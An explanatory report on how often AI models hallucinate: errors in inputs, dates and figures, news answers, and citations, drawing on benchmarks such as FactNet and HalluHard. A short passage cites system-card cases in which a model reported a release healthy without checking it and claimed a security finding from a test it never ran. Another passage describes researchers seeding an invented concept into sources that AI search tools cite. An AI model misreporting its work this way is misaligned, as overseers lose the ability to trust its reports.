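Claude Mythos 5.1 became more careful with inputs but less cautious about closed-book facts. Anthropic's evidence on inputs comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions. One AI model set up each scenario and played the user, and another scored Mythos 5.1 on several dozen kinds of behavior. Misrepresenting something the user had said earlier also counted as an input hallucination.

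The scores depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose, so the company cautions that they are mainly useful for comparing models. The scores don't show how often Mythos 5.1 invents a file's contents in ordinary use. Another Claude model, Mythos 5, did the scoring, and it could share some of the tested model's blind spots.

### Correct data can still lead to a wrong conclusion

Suppose a manager gives a model this table from a quarterly report and asks for a short summary.

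| Region | Revenue, Q3 2025 ($ million) | Revenue, Q3 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 44 |
| South | 30 | 33 |
| East | 20 | 23 |
| West | 10 | |

The model points out that West's figure for 2026 is missing. It then writes that revenue was $100 million, unchanged from a year earlier.

The model is right that West's 2026 figure is missing, and it adds up both columns correctly, but the 2025 total covers four regions and the 2026 total only three. Revenue in the three regions with both figures grew from $90 million to $100 million, or 11.1%. Growth for the whole company is unknown, but it must be positive if West had any revenue in 2026. If West earned $10 million again, the company grew 10%.

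The model flagged the missing figure and then calculated the total without it. The warning may even do some harm, because a manager who sees it has more reason to trust the next sentence. A spreadsheet wouldn't help, since its sum function would also skip the blank cell and return 100.

Other mistakes don't depend on the blank cell. If the model compared the right three regions but divided the $10 million increase by the new total instead of the old one, it would report growth of 10%, not 11.1%. It might also write that North grew fastest because North's revenue rose by the largest amount, $4 million, even though North grew by 10% and East by 15%.

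The model could also write that East grew because of a new warehouse. Nothing in the table supports this. Even if a warehouse opened in East that quarter, revenue might have risen for another reason.

An instruction such as "tell me if any data are missing" doesn't prevent these errors. The table has every number the model needs to compare North and East, so the model has no gap to report. To catch the error, it would have to check whether its conclusion follows from the numbers. A program or a second reader can recalculate a growth rate, but usually can't settle a claim about causes from the same table.

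Claims of novelty are even harder, because they depend on everything others have already done. A model may search the literature, find no identical study and conclude that an idea is new when it is a small variation on existing work.

Anthropic saw this problem when teams that included biology experts used Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, for research exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare-earth elements. In the system card findings that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive" failures of judgment. The model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and cited literature that was only superficially relevant.

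Even so, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare-earth exercise. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Anthropic uses "calibrated" more loosely here than studies that compare stated confidence with how often answers are right. The conclusion on novelty is an expert judgment of a small number of projects, so we can't use it to estimate how often the model's claims of novelty will be wrong.

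Anthropic had found related problems in Mythos 5.1. Biology and biosecurity experts who tested it reported that some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses, that some calculations were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and that it tended to overstate what a design could achieve. They tested a version that lacked some safety training, which Anthropic suspects made the problems worse.

Mythos 5.1 readily revised its optimistic plans when testers challenged them. Users who knew enough to question its recommendations caught more of the errors, while others kept building on them. So asking the model to defend a conclusion can help, but least when the user doesn't know which part to question.

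Mythos 5.1's greater care with files therefore didn't stop it from inventing a dose or overstating the result of a design.

Some wrong conclusions do involve evidence that is missing because the model never collected it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes a case in which the model reported that a software release was healthy without checking it enough. In another, the model concluded that it had found a security issue based on a test it hadn't run. To avoid these errors, the model would have had to notice that its own work was incomplete, not that someone had removed a file.

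These errors are easier to detect than a mistaken cause, because a reviewer can compare the model's final report with the record of what it did. Anthropic automated this comparison for training tasks. On the tasks used for both Mythos 5.1 and earlier models, Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted the record in 0.18% of cases, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The check was designed to flag only clear-cut contradictions, so it probably misses many subtler ones. It also doesn't test whether conclusions that are consistent with the record are correct. If a model ran every test it said it ran but misread the results, its account of its actions would still be accurate.

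### Search fills gaps in memory and adds new ways to be wrong

Web search should help with facts because the model can read a document instead of relying on memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking did especially well with browsing on, with a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including finance and tax, law, and current events. OpenAI used prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had another model with web access check the responses for errors.

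These figures suggest that a model with search can get most ordinary facts right. But the checking model may miss an error if it finds the same mistaken page as the model it is checking. Users may also see errors more often than a low per-claim error rate suggests, because a response can contain many claims. If 1% of claims are wrong and each response contains 20 claims, about 18% of responses will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent.

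Independent tests on news questions have found far more errors. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major problems with accuracy in 20%.

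The broadcasters wanted to know whether the errors in an earlier BBC study were isolated and whether the assistants had since improved. They concluded that assistants routinely misrepresent the news in every language and territory they tested, whichever product people use.

In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a larger study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. *Introducing NewsBench*, from Forum AI, says the study collected 12,542 responses to 3,136 prompts. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok did worst, at nearly 52%.

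The study found that 90% of the election answers failed in some way, but that figure also covers political bias and poor choice of sources, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The 36% figure is closer to one, and it is still very high for answers that people might use when deciding how to vote.

The two news studies show that chatbots still make many errors when they can draw on published sources. Neither study compares the same chatbot with and without search, so they don't show that search makes answers worse. They also used different questions, products and standards, so they can't show whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026.

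Tests by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, help explain why. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. If each chatbot answered every question once a day, it would have given about 1,540 answers.

Fact-checkers scored the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or failed to reflect a change in a policy or figure.

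Several chatbots also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, a page about prescription charges may be accurate for England but wrong for Scotland, where prescriptions are free. A chatbot that repeats it to someone in Scotland gives a wrong answer, even though it found a genuine source and read it correctly.

When a model finds an outdated page or a rule for the wrong country, the document seems to answer the question. No data seems to be missing, so the model has little reason to abstain. To avoid the error, it has to notice that the document is old or applies somewhere else, which may take knowledge it doesn't have.

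By repeating the questions, Full Fact could also see whether the answers stayed the same. It found a few clear inconsistencies, including a case in which one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A user who asks only once cannot tell whether they got the good answer or the bad one.

Developers have objected to some of Full Fact's methods. For a separate analysis of false claims about AI-generated images, wars and the royal family, Full Fact accessed the models through a developer channel. Google said that this channel gave access to outdated Gemini models and wasn't representative of how most people use AI. It added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them.

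Full Fact heard a similar objection about ChatGPT. The objection is a fair reason not to apply that analysis directly to the consumer apps, which may use newer models and different search tools. But many companies build products on the developer channel, and their users may see answers more like the ones Full Fact received.

The language of a question can affect which facts a search finds. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six chatbots using questions drawn from six regional BBC news services, only one of which publishes in English. Yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most often were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. The chatbots also performed worse in Hindi.

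Stanford HAI warns that English-language sources may report different figures from local ones. For example, a local newspaper may have a more current count of flood victims than an international report. A chatbot could quote the international figure correctly and still give an outdated total.

Search helps less with conclusions, because a model that finds the right facts may still combine them wrongly. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of this judgment. Researchers gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

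The models struggled, though carefully selected evidence could help them. The test is strict, since even people who agree on the facts might disagree about whether a claim is "False" or "Pants on Fire". But the results suggest that the choice of evidence matters, and in ordinary use the chatbot makes that choice itself.

In the revenue example, a search might find West's missing figure. If West earned $11 million, the model could correctly calculate that the company's revenue grew by 11%. But the search might instead return West's revenue for the previous quarter. The table would then look complete, and the model would have no blank cell to warn the manager about.

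## Are dates and figures wrong more often than other facts?

In the clearest published comparison, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got dates wrong more often than any other type of fact, and about twice as often as measurements. Other studies show that models recall some statistics almost perfectly and others hardly at all, so no single error rate describes all figures.

### GPT-4o's errors by type of fact

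Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, link statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to supporting passages in Wikipedia. To test what models know without these passages, they sampled 2,000 facts, 500 each about times, relationships, quantities and places. They turned each fact into a closed-book question, such as "When was Albert Einstein born?", and accepted alternative names and equivalent date formats and units when marking answers.

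The 2,000 facts span several groups of languages. For the English ones, GPT-4o's results were:

| Type of fact | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 63.4% | 34.2% | 2.4% |
| Relationships between people or organizations | 65.8% | 31.7% | 2.5% |
| Measured quantities | 80.9% | 16.5% | 2.6% |
| Places | 84.8% | 12.8% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o was wrong about dates almost three times as often as about places, yet it refused questions about each equally rarely. Users therefore couldn't tell from its refusals that its dates were less reliable.

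The 2.5-percentage-point gap between dates and relationships may be due to chance. If a third of the 2,000 facts were English, each type would have only about 167 questions, too few to establish a difference that small. The gap between dates and measurements is too large to explain by chance.

Many of the errors were true facts attached to the wrong event, person or thing. Shen and colleagues attributed 28% of the errors to substituted dates, such as a death date given as a birth date, and 34% to confusion between related people or things with similar names. Another 24% were wrong values with the right units. Only 14% had no clear source.

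Evidence from real conversations suggests the same, though less clearly. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 41% of 400 dialogues. The share was 60% for dialogues about dates, time and the calendar, and also 60% for those about math and numbers. But these topics mix recall with calculation, and each topic had few dialogues because the 400 were spread over at least ten topics.

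### Newer models and financial figures

No comparable breakdown appears to exist for the leading models of late 2026. Google's closed-book test FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions, sorted by type of answer, such as date, number or place. But *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives only overall scores for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. AA-Omniscience reports results by subject, not by type of answer. So GPT-4o's 34% isn't an estimate for a current model, and the order of the four types may differ for newer models.

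Some narrower tests do include newer models. *MacroLens* (2026) gave models 200 pairs of a stock ticker and a date, none later than June 2025, and asked for the closing price. GPT-5.1 declined every time. Gemini 3 Flash gave a price for 55.5% of the pairs, but came within 5% of the true price for only 8.5% of all pairs, so roughly 85% of the prices it gave were off by more than 5%. Errors on the same type of fact therefore ranged from none to more than 90, depending on the model.

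Models remember some economic figures very well. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that GPT-4o could give unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point and the exact level of the S&P 500 stock index on certain dates. It also recalled share prices better for prominent companies and recent periods.

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) got more mixed results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model recalled US unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but missed many of the quarterly swings in economic growth and industrial production. One likely reason is that growth can jump by several points from one quarter to the next, while unemployment usually changes slowly enough that even a vague memory of the period gives nearly the right number.

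Familiarity affects how often models get company revenue wrong. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models more than 197,000 questions about the annual revenue of US listed companies between 1980 and 2022. They accepted any answer within 10% of the true figure. Meta's Llama 3 70B was right for 54% of companies when asked about 2017 revenue, but only 6% when asked about 1995.

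Wrong figures were also more common for large companies and recent years, where the models were most often right. When a company's market value was ten times higher, the odds that Llama 3 70B gave the right revenue were about 2.7 times higher, and the odds that it gave a wrong figure were about 1.2 times higher. It abstained less both because it could answer more questions correctly and because it guessed more. So someone asking about a famous company is more likely to get the right figure, but less likely to get an "I don't know" when the model doesn't have it.

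### Why a nearby value is an easy mistake

If a bridge opened in 1934, a sentence that says it opened in 1936 reads just as well. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 375 false numerical answers from HaluEval, a collection of deliberately induced hallucinations. Most gave a number with as many digits as the correct one.

Models can get names wrong in the same way. In a Japanese test that the researchers also examined, models often replaced a person with someone of the same type, such as another former prime minister. But such a name has fewer possible wrong answers than a date, because Japan has had only several dozen prime ministers and a decade has more than 3,600 days.

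A date is also harder to infer from the rest of a sentence than a place is. A footballer with a Portuguese name who played for Portuguese clubs was probably born in Portugal, but nothing about his name or career suggests he was born on 14 March. This may be why GPT-4o did best on geographic facts. It is also why Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example in their proof about errors on arbitrary facts.

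A full date has three parts, and one wrong part makes the whole date false. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each of the day, month and year right, it would get the full date right 73% of the time.

Models also have trouble with quantities that change, because the training text contains both old and new values. The US government, for example, publishes a first estimate of economic growth and revises it later. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures were a mixture of the two, whichever one they asked for. They averaged several answers to each question, so some of the mixing could come from averaging answers that each gave one figure or the other. But a single answer could also be a blend of the two that no agency ever published.

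The quantities in *FactNet* include elevations, areas and heights, which rarely change. GPT-4o's fairly low error rate on them is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on figures that change often, such as revenue or growth.

### Knowing the year but not the day

Suppose a model has learned that two countries signed a border treaty in the 1840s, but not the exact date. Its training data contains many sentences of the form "signed on 14 March 1846", so when a user asks when the treaty was signed, it starts its answer the same way. After "signed on", the sentence needs a date, and the model supplies a plausible one. If every day of the decade were equally likely, that date would have a 1 in 3,653 chance of being right. "In the 1840s" would have been correct and, for many purposes, precise enough.

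Instructions can also force too much precision. In early trials by Crane and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often gave a range or no answer. The researchers needed single numbers to compare with the official series, so they told the model always to answer and to avoid ranges. As a result, it could no longer show how precisely it remembered a figure.

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) proposed a fairer way to mark such answers. If the question is when Barack Obama was born, both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" count as correct, though the first is more informative. Under this marking, a method that samples several answers and returns what they have in common raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

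In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) tested four fairly small open models on the birth and death dates of prominent people. Many of the wrong dates contained the right year. When they cut the answers down to the year, accuracy rose from 38% to 75% for Ministral 3 3B and from 50% to 83% for Gemma 4 31B.

Less precise answers are easier to get right but tell the user less. Ellinger and Groh therefore give a correct full date 1 point, an abstention 0 and any wrong answer −1. A correct but less precise answer gets a score between 0 and 1, depending on how far it narrows down a period of 1,000 years. If the answer covers *w* years, the score is

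log(1,000 ÷ *w*) ÷ log(365,000),

where 365,000 is the approximate number of days in the period. A correct year scores 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. If a model has a 30% chance of knowing the day of a treaty and a 90% chance of knowing the year, the full date is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40 on average. The year alone is worth 0.9 × 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.39.

They then trained the models to choose the precision themselves. They sampled 20 answers to each question and found the most precise value that at least 16 agreed on. If the answers gave different days but the same year, the model learned to answer with the year. If the answers had too little in common, it learned to answer "I don't know".

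After this training, Ministral scored 0.30 per date question, compared with 0.15 when Ellinger and Groh just cut its original answers to the year. The trained model was right slightly less often (70% against 75%), but its answers could be more precise than a year. Gemma, the largest of the four models, scored 0.16 after training, compared with 0.30 when its original answers were cut to the year. On other kinds of questions, the trained Gemma often gave a wrong answer where the original had abstained, so training a model to give vaguer answers can make it less cautious.

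Prompting alone helped much less. Ellinger and Groh told the untrained models to give the most precise answer they could rely on, and to be vaguer or abstain when unsure. Accuracy on dates rose by about 7 percentage points for Gemma and by about 1 point or less for the others.

Asking a model only for the year may not work as well as asking for the full date and keeping the year. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports that the best of 18 models could reliably tell right dates from wrong ones for only 6% of the popular facts tested. Knowledge of a date at one level of precision often didn't carry over to another.

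A model that gives a wrong date may still be able to give the right one. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) put questions about recurring events of 2020 and 2022 to ten small models, 150 times each. For many questions, the same model gave both right and wrong answers. These models had no post-training, so the results may not apply to finished assistants.

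### Outdated facts and events after the training cutoff

A model's training data end at a cutoff date, so without search it has no information about later changes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) separates outdated answers from invented ones by asking about the "most recent" event of some kind. If a model's data end in 2023, Tokyo is the correct host of the most recent Summer Olympics as of that cutoff. The answer is outdated, though not invented, for someone asking in 2026, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024.

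Models are also unreliable when they state their own cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while Anthropic gives January 2025. The benchmark's tests found boundaries in the model's knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. Claude 3 Opus gave its cutoff as 2021, about two years earlier than the date Anthropic gives.

Training data may include less about the last few years before the cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years afterward. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy on company revenue was lower for 2021 and 2022 than for 2018 to 2020, though they don't settle on a cause.

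A model may also abstain on events it does have information about. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and describes one model that, in line with its cutoff, denied having information about anything from November 2023 onward.

Rejecting a real event as false is a more troublesome error. A model trained on text up to 2024 has learned that Francis is pope, so it may wrongly correct a user who mentions that Leo XIV became pope in May 2025.

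Models can be less accurate at fact-checking claims from after their training cutoff. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 70% of claims from before 2024 correctly, but only 49% of later ones. These percentages don't show how many of the errors were true claims it rejected, and the later claims may also have been harder for other reasons.

For figures, the drop can be even sharper. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth had been above 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right about 98% of the time for quarters before its October 2023 cutoff and 40% for later ones. In Crane and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave figures for quarters as late as 2027, although its training data ended in 2024. It was clear from the full responses that these were forecasts, but someone who saw only the final numbers couldn't have told them from remembered statistics.

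### How much depends on the questions and the marking

Error rates for dates depend heavily on which dates a test asks for. About a third of the questions in SimpleQA ask for a date, and 119 ask when Colombian municipalities were founded, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which presents a cleaned-up version of the test. A model could do badly on the Colombian questions because it knows little about small towns in Colombia, even if it has no particular trouble with dates.

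Results are very different for easier questions. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) checked birth and death years from language models against Wikidata and found 20 of 21 correct. The check was small and covered only years.

Models don't always invent dates more often than other facts. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 1.4% of prompts about dates and 4.0% of those about places. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 24% and 39%. Both models are small and old by current standards.

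Strict marking inflates the error rates for numbers. In SimpleQA, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 54 UN missions and other bodies in 2019 is 8,282, and the original grader marked 8,333 as wrong. Haas and colleagues added a range of acceptable answers to questions like this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4. Only about 200 of the questions had numerical answers, so the increase suggests that about one in ten of the model's numerical answers had been marked wrong for a near miss.

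Shah and colleagues allowed a 10% tolerance for revenue, but dates can't have the same kind of margin. For a treaty signed in 1846, a 10% tolerance would accept any year from 1662 to 2030. Error rates for revenue and dates therefore reflect different standards of precision.

Ellinger and Groh asked about both dates and places for the same group of people, so their results show how much this matters. The table gives the accuracy of the untrained models.

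| Model | Dates as given | Dates cut to the year | Places as given | Places cut to the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 75% | 44% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 84% | 40% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 83% | 59% | not reported |

With the answers as given, Ministral and Gemma did worse on dates than on places, while Qwen did better on dates. After the cuts, both models with a full set of results did better on dates. Places are harder to match automatically, which may have lowered the scores on places somewhat. Even so, GPT-4o's large gap between dates and places in *FactNet* might have shrunk or reversed if the questions had asked only for years and countries.

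## How often are sources invented or misdescribed?

Recent models rarely invent sources. Queen and Zou (2026) found this in *The shelf life of LLM findings* when they repeated a 2023 test in which more than half of ChatGPT's citations were fake. More often, models cite a real source for something it doesn't contain. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested two leading models of late 2025 on research questions with web search switched on. In 23% of one model's cited claims and 46% of the other's, the source was real but didn't fully support the claim.

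### Three ways a citation can fail

A lawyer might cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), in which the US Supreme Court ruled racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. "347 U.S. 483" means that the decision begins on page 483 of volume 347 of the court's official reports.

A model can get a legal citation wrong in three ways. It can cite a case that no court ever decided (a fabricated reference). It can cite *Brown v. Board of Education* but give the year as 1955 instead of 1954 (a real reference with wrong details). Or it can cite the 1954 decision correctly but claim that it set a deadline for desegregating schools, which it did not (an unsupporting reference).

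A reader can detect an invented case in seconds by searching a legal database, and can detect a wrong year by checking the database entry. But they have to read the decision to find out whether it supports the claim. Two postgraduate students who checked just over 120 claims against the cited papers for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first.

Many users check a reference only by clicking its link. If the link opens the work the model named, the reference isn't fabricated, but the year or the authors may still be wrong, and the work may not support the claim. The link can also open a different document, so even this check requires reading the title.

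A Google Scholar entry is weaker evidence that a source exists than a working link, because Google Scholar can create an entry for a work it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations there. Its supposed authors had published real work on similar topics, which made it more believable. Tay also points out that ghost references existed before language models, so a model didn't necessarily invent this one.

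A chatbot asked to check a reference from memory can easily mistake a paper it has never seen for one that doesn't exist. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models as citation checkers, found that many of them wrongly flagged far more real papers from 2024 and 2025 than from 2021 to 2023. They seemed good at catching fake papers from the later period only because they flagged nearly everything. Two models with more recent training data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, didn't have this problem.

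### How HalluHard checks citations

Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One law question concerns a mechanic on trial for assault. The night before the alleged crime, he told someone that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model must explain whether that person may testify about what he said.

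The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published in 2023 or earlier, so the papers were probably in the models' training data. Half had more than 1,000 citations, and the other half had between 5 and 30.

A second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two answers, so each conversation contains three answers. In law, research and medicine, the instructions require the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

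A program then extracts up to five cited claims from each answer. A judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini searches for the cited source, opens the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. To save money, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 opening questions in each of these three fields, for at most 1,500 claims per model and field.

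In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Anyone who checked only the title and authors would have missed the error.

Under the judge's instructions for legal cases, a reference fails if one detail is wrong, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. A true statement with the wrong page number therefore counts as a hallucination, so the rates are higher than the share of statements that are false. But the program extracts only claims that have a citation, so false statements without one aren't counted.

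The judge also makes mistakes. On the claims the two students checked, it agreed with them on 97% of the references but only 88% of the decisions on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those decisions. These figures come from just ten answers, all to research questions, so the rates for unsupported claims could easily be off by several percentage points.

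Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for invented software instead. For example, an answer fails if it tells the user to install a package that doesn't exist or calls a function that a real package doesn't have.

### What search improves

The table gives the percentage of claims that failed in law, research and medicine, and the percentage of whole answers that failed in coding, all rounded to whole numbers.

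| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85% | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54% | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38% | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30% | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |
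| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80% | 70% | 94% | 95% | 62% |

The coding column isn't directly comparable with the others, because one invented function fails a whole answer. If research answers were scored the same way, Opus 4.5 with search, which fails on 30% of claims, would fail on about 83% of answers, assuming five claims per answer and independent errors. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would make the true figure lower.

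Larger models did better within each family. The caution that kept Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong answers down on AA-Omniscience didn't help it here. Fan and colleagues found that models abstain much less in long, open-ended answers than in short ones. A model writing several paragraphs with citations also has many more chances to get something wrong.

Search cut the average rate for both models that Fan and colleagues tested with it, but the benefit varied by field. Opus 4.5 improved greatly in research and medicine, while GPT-5.2 Thinking improved less in those fields. The rate rose by 2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 Thinking in law and slightly for Opus 4.5 in coding, though both increases could be due to chance.

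For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also give separate failure rates for references and content. With these, we can divide the claims into those with a bad reference, those with a correct reference that doesn't support them, and those that pass both checks.

| Model | Reference invented or wrong | Reference correct, claim unsupported | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
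| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but it was much less reliable at making the claims match their sources. When GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a correct reference, the source didn't support the claim 66% of the time without search and 49% with it. For Opus 4.5, search reduced the share from 74% to 24%.

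A search result contains a paper's title, authors and year, so a model can copy them, but the details of the paper's findings are usually in the full text. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and Fan and colleagues report that the models couldn't open PDFs directly from the links they retrieved. A model that can't open a paper has only its citation details and a rough idea of its topic, and may make up the findings.

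Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's title appears in many places in the training data, but its detailed contents appear only in the paper itself. This would explain why unsupported claims were more common than bad references even when models didn't use search.

Paywalls may make the problem worse. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Poe and Dryer, 2026) found that AI-written literature reviews cited a few foundational articles from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster from 2023 onward, with little in between. Poe and Dryer blamed the gap on publishers' barriers to access. A reader who checked every reference in such a review could find them all genuine without noticing that three decades of research were largely missing.

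Part of Opus 4.5's advantage probably comes from the kind of source it cited. Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. An encyclopedia article is easier to open and summarize correctly, but a specialist may need the original study. So the lower failure rate doesn't prove that Opus 4.5 reads research papers more accurately.

A claim can pass both checks and still be false, because the source may be wrong. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week. The same method failed for most of the researchers' other topics, but when it works, the tool links to a real page that supports the false claim.

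### Why a wrong reference comes back

Each time a user sends a message, the model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If one of those answers cited a paper that doesn't exist, nothing marks the citation as false, and the model may cite the paper again as though the user had supplied it.

Fan and colleagues asked models research questions and counted how often they repeated wrong references from their first answers in later ones. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%) without reasoning and 19 of 152 (12.5%) with it. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%), although it made more errors in its first answers.

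In law, research and medicine, failure rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their earlier mistakes. This probably explains part of the rise, but most wrong references did not reappear, so many of the later errors must have been new. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In law, for example, the model playing the user was instructed to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, which call for more detail than a broad opening question.

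Coding conversations, by contrast, had fewer failures in later answers. They usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for invention.

A user who finds a fake reference can start a new conversation, which removes the reference from the model's input. The model could still invent the same reference again, but not by copying its earlier answer.

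More reasoning reduced errors for some models. On law questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims without reasoning and 25.7% at high effort, though it did worse at medium effort than at low. Opus 4.5 failed on around 45% of claims at every setting, but it cited 1,073 different sources at high effort, up from 734 at low. Its answers therefore contained more failed claims in total at high effort, about 650 of the claims checked, up from about 550 at low.

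### Do the newest models still invent references?

Queen and Zou, at Stanford University, studied how long published findings about language models remain true. They chose 50 widely cited findings and repeated the original tests on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend to each result and compared the trend's value on 30 September 2026 with the original finding.

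A finding counted as "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

Early findings on fabricated citations are out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to newer models. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely cited works that don't exist, though some other models still fabricated citations. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their results to mean that the rate for the current leading models is at or close to zero.

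The direct results for the two newest models are more informative than the label "expired". A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a finding could expire while one citation in nine was still fake. It could also expire while the effect remained strong in individual models, because the label depends on the overall trend.

A rate near zero in Queen and Zou's citation test is compatible with failure rates of 30% or more on HalluHard, because their test checks only whether the cited work exists. HalluHard also checks whether the details are right and whether the work supports the claim. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a bad reference for only 6.4% of its research claims, and some of those references may have been real papers with a wrong detail. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test for fabricated references alone, even though more than half of its claims failed.

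The two results differ more without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Opus 4.5 had bad references for 28% and 39% of their research claims, which is too often to call "rarely". The gap may be due to improvements in newer models, since every model in the HalluHard paper dates from 2025.

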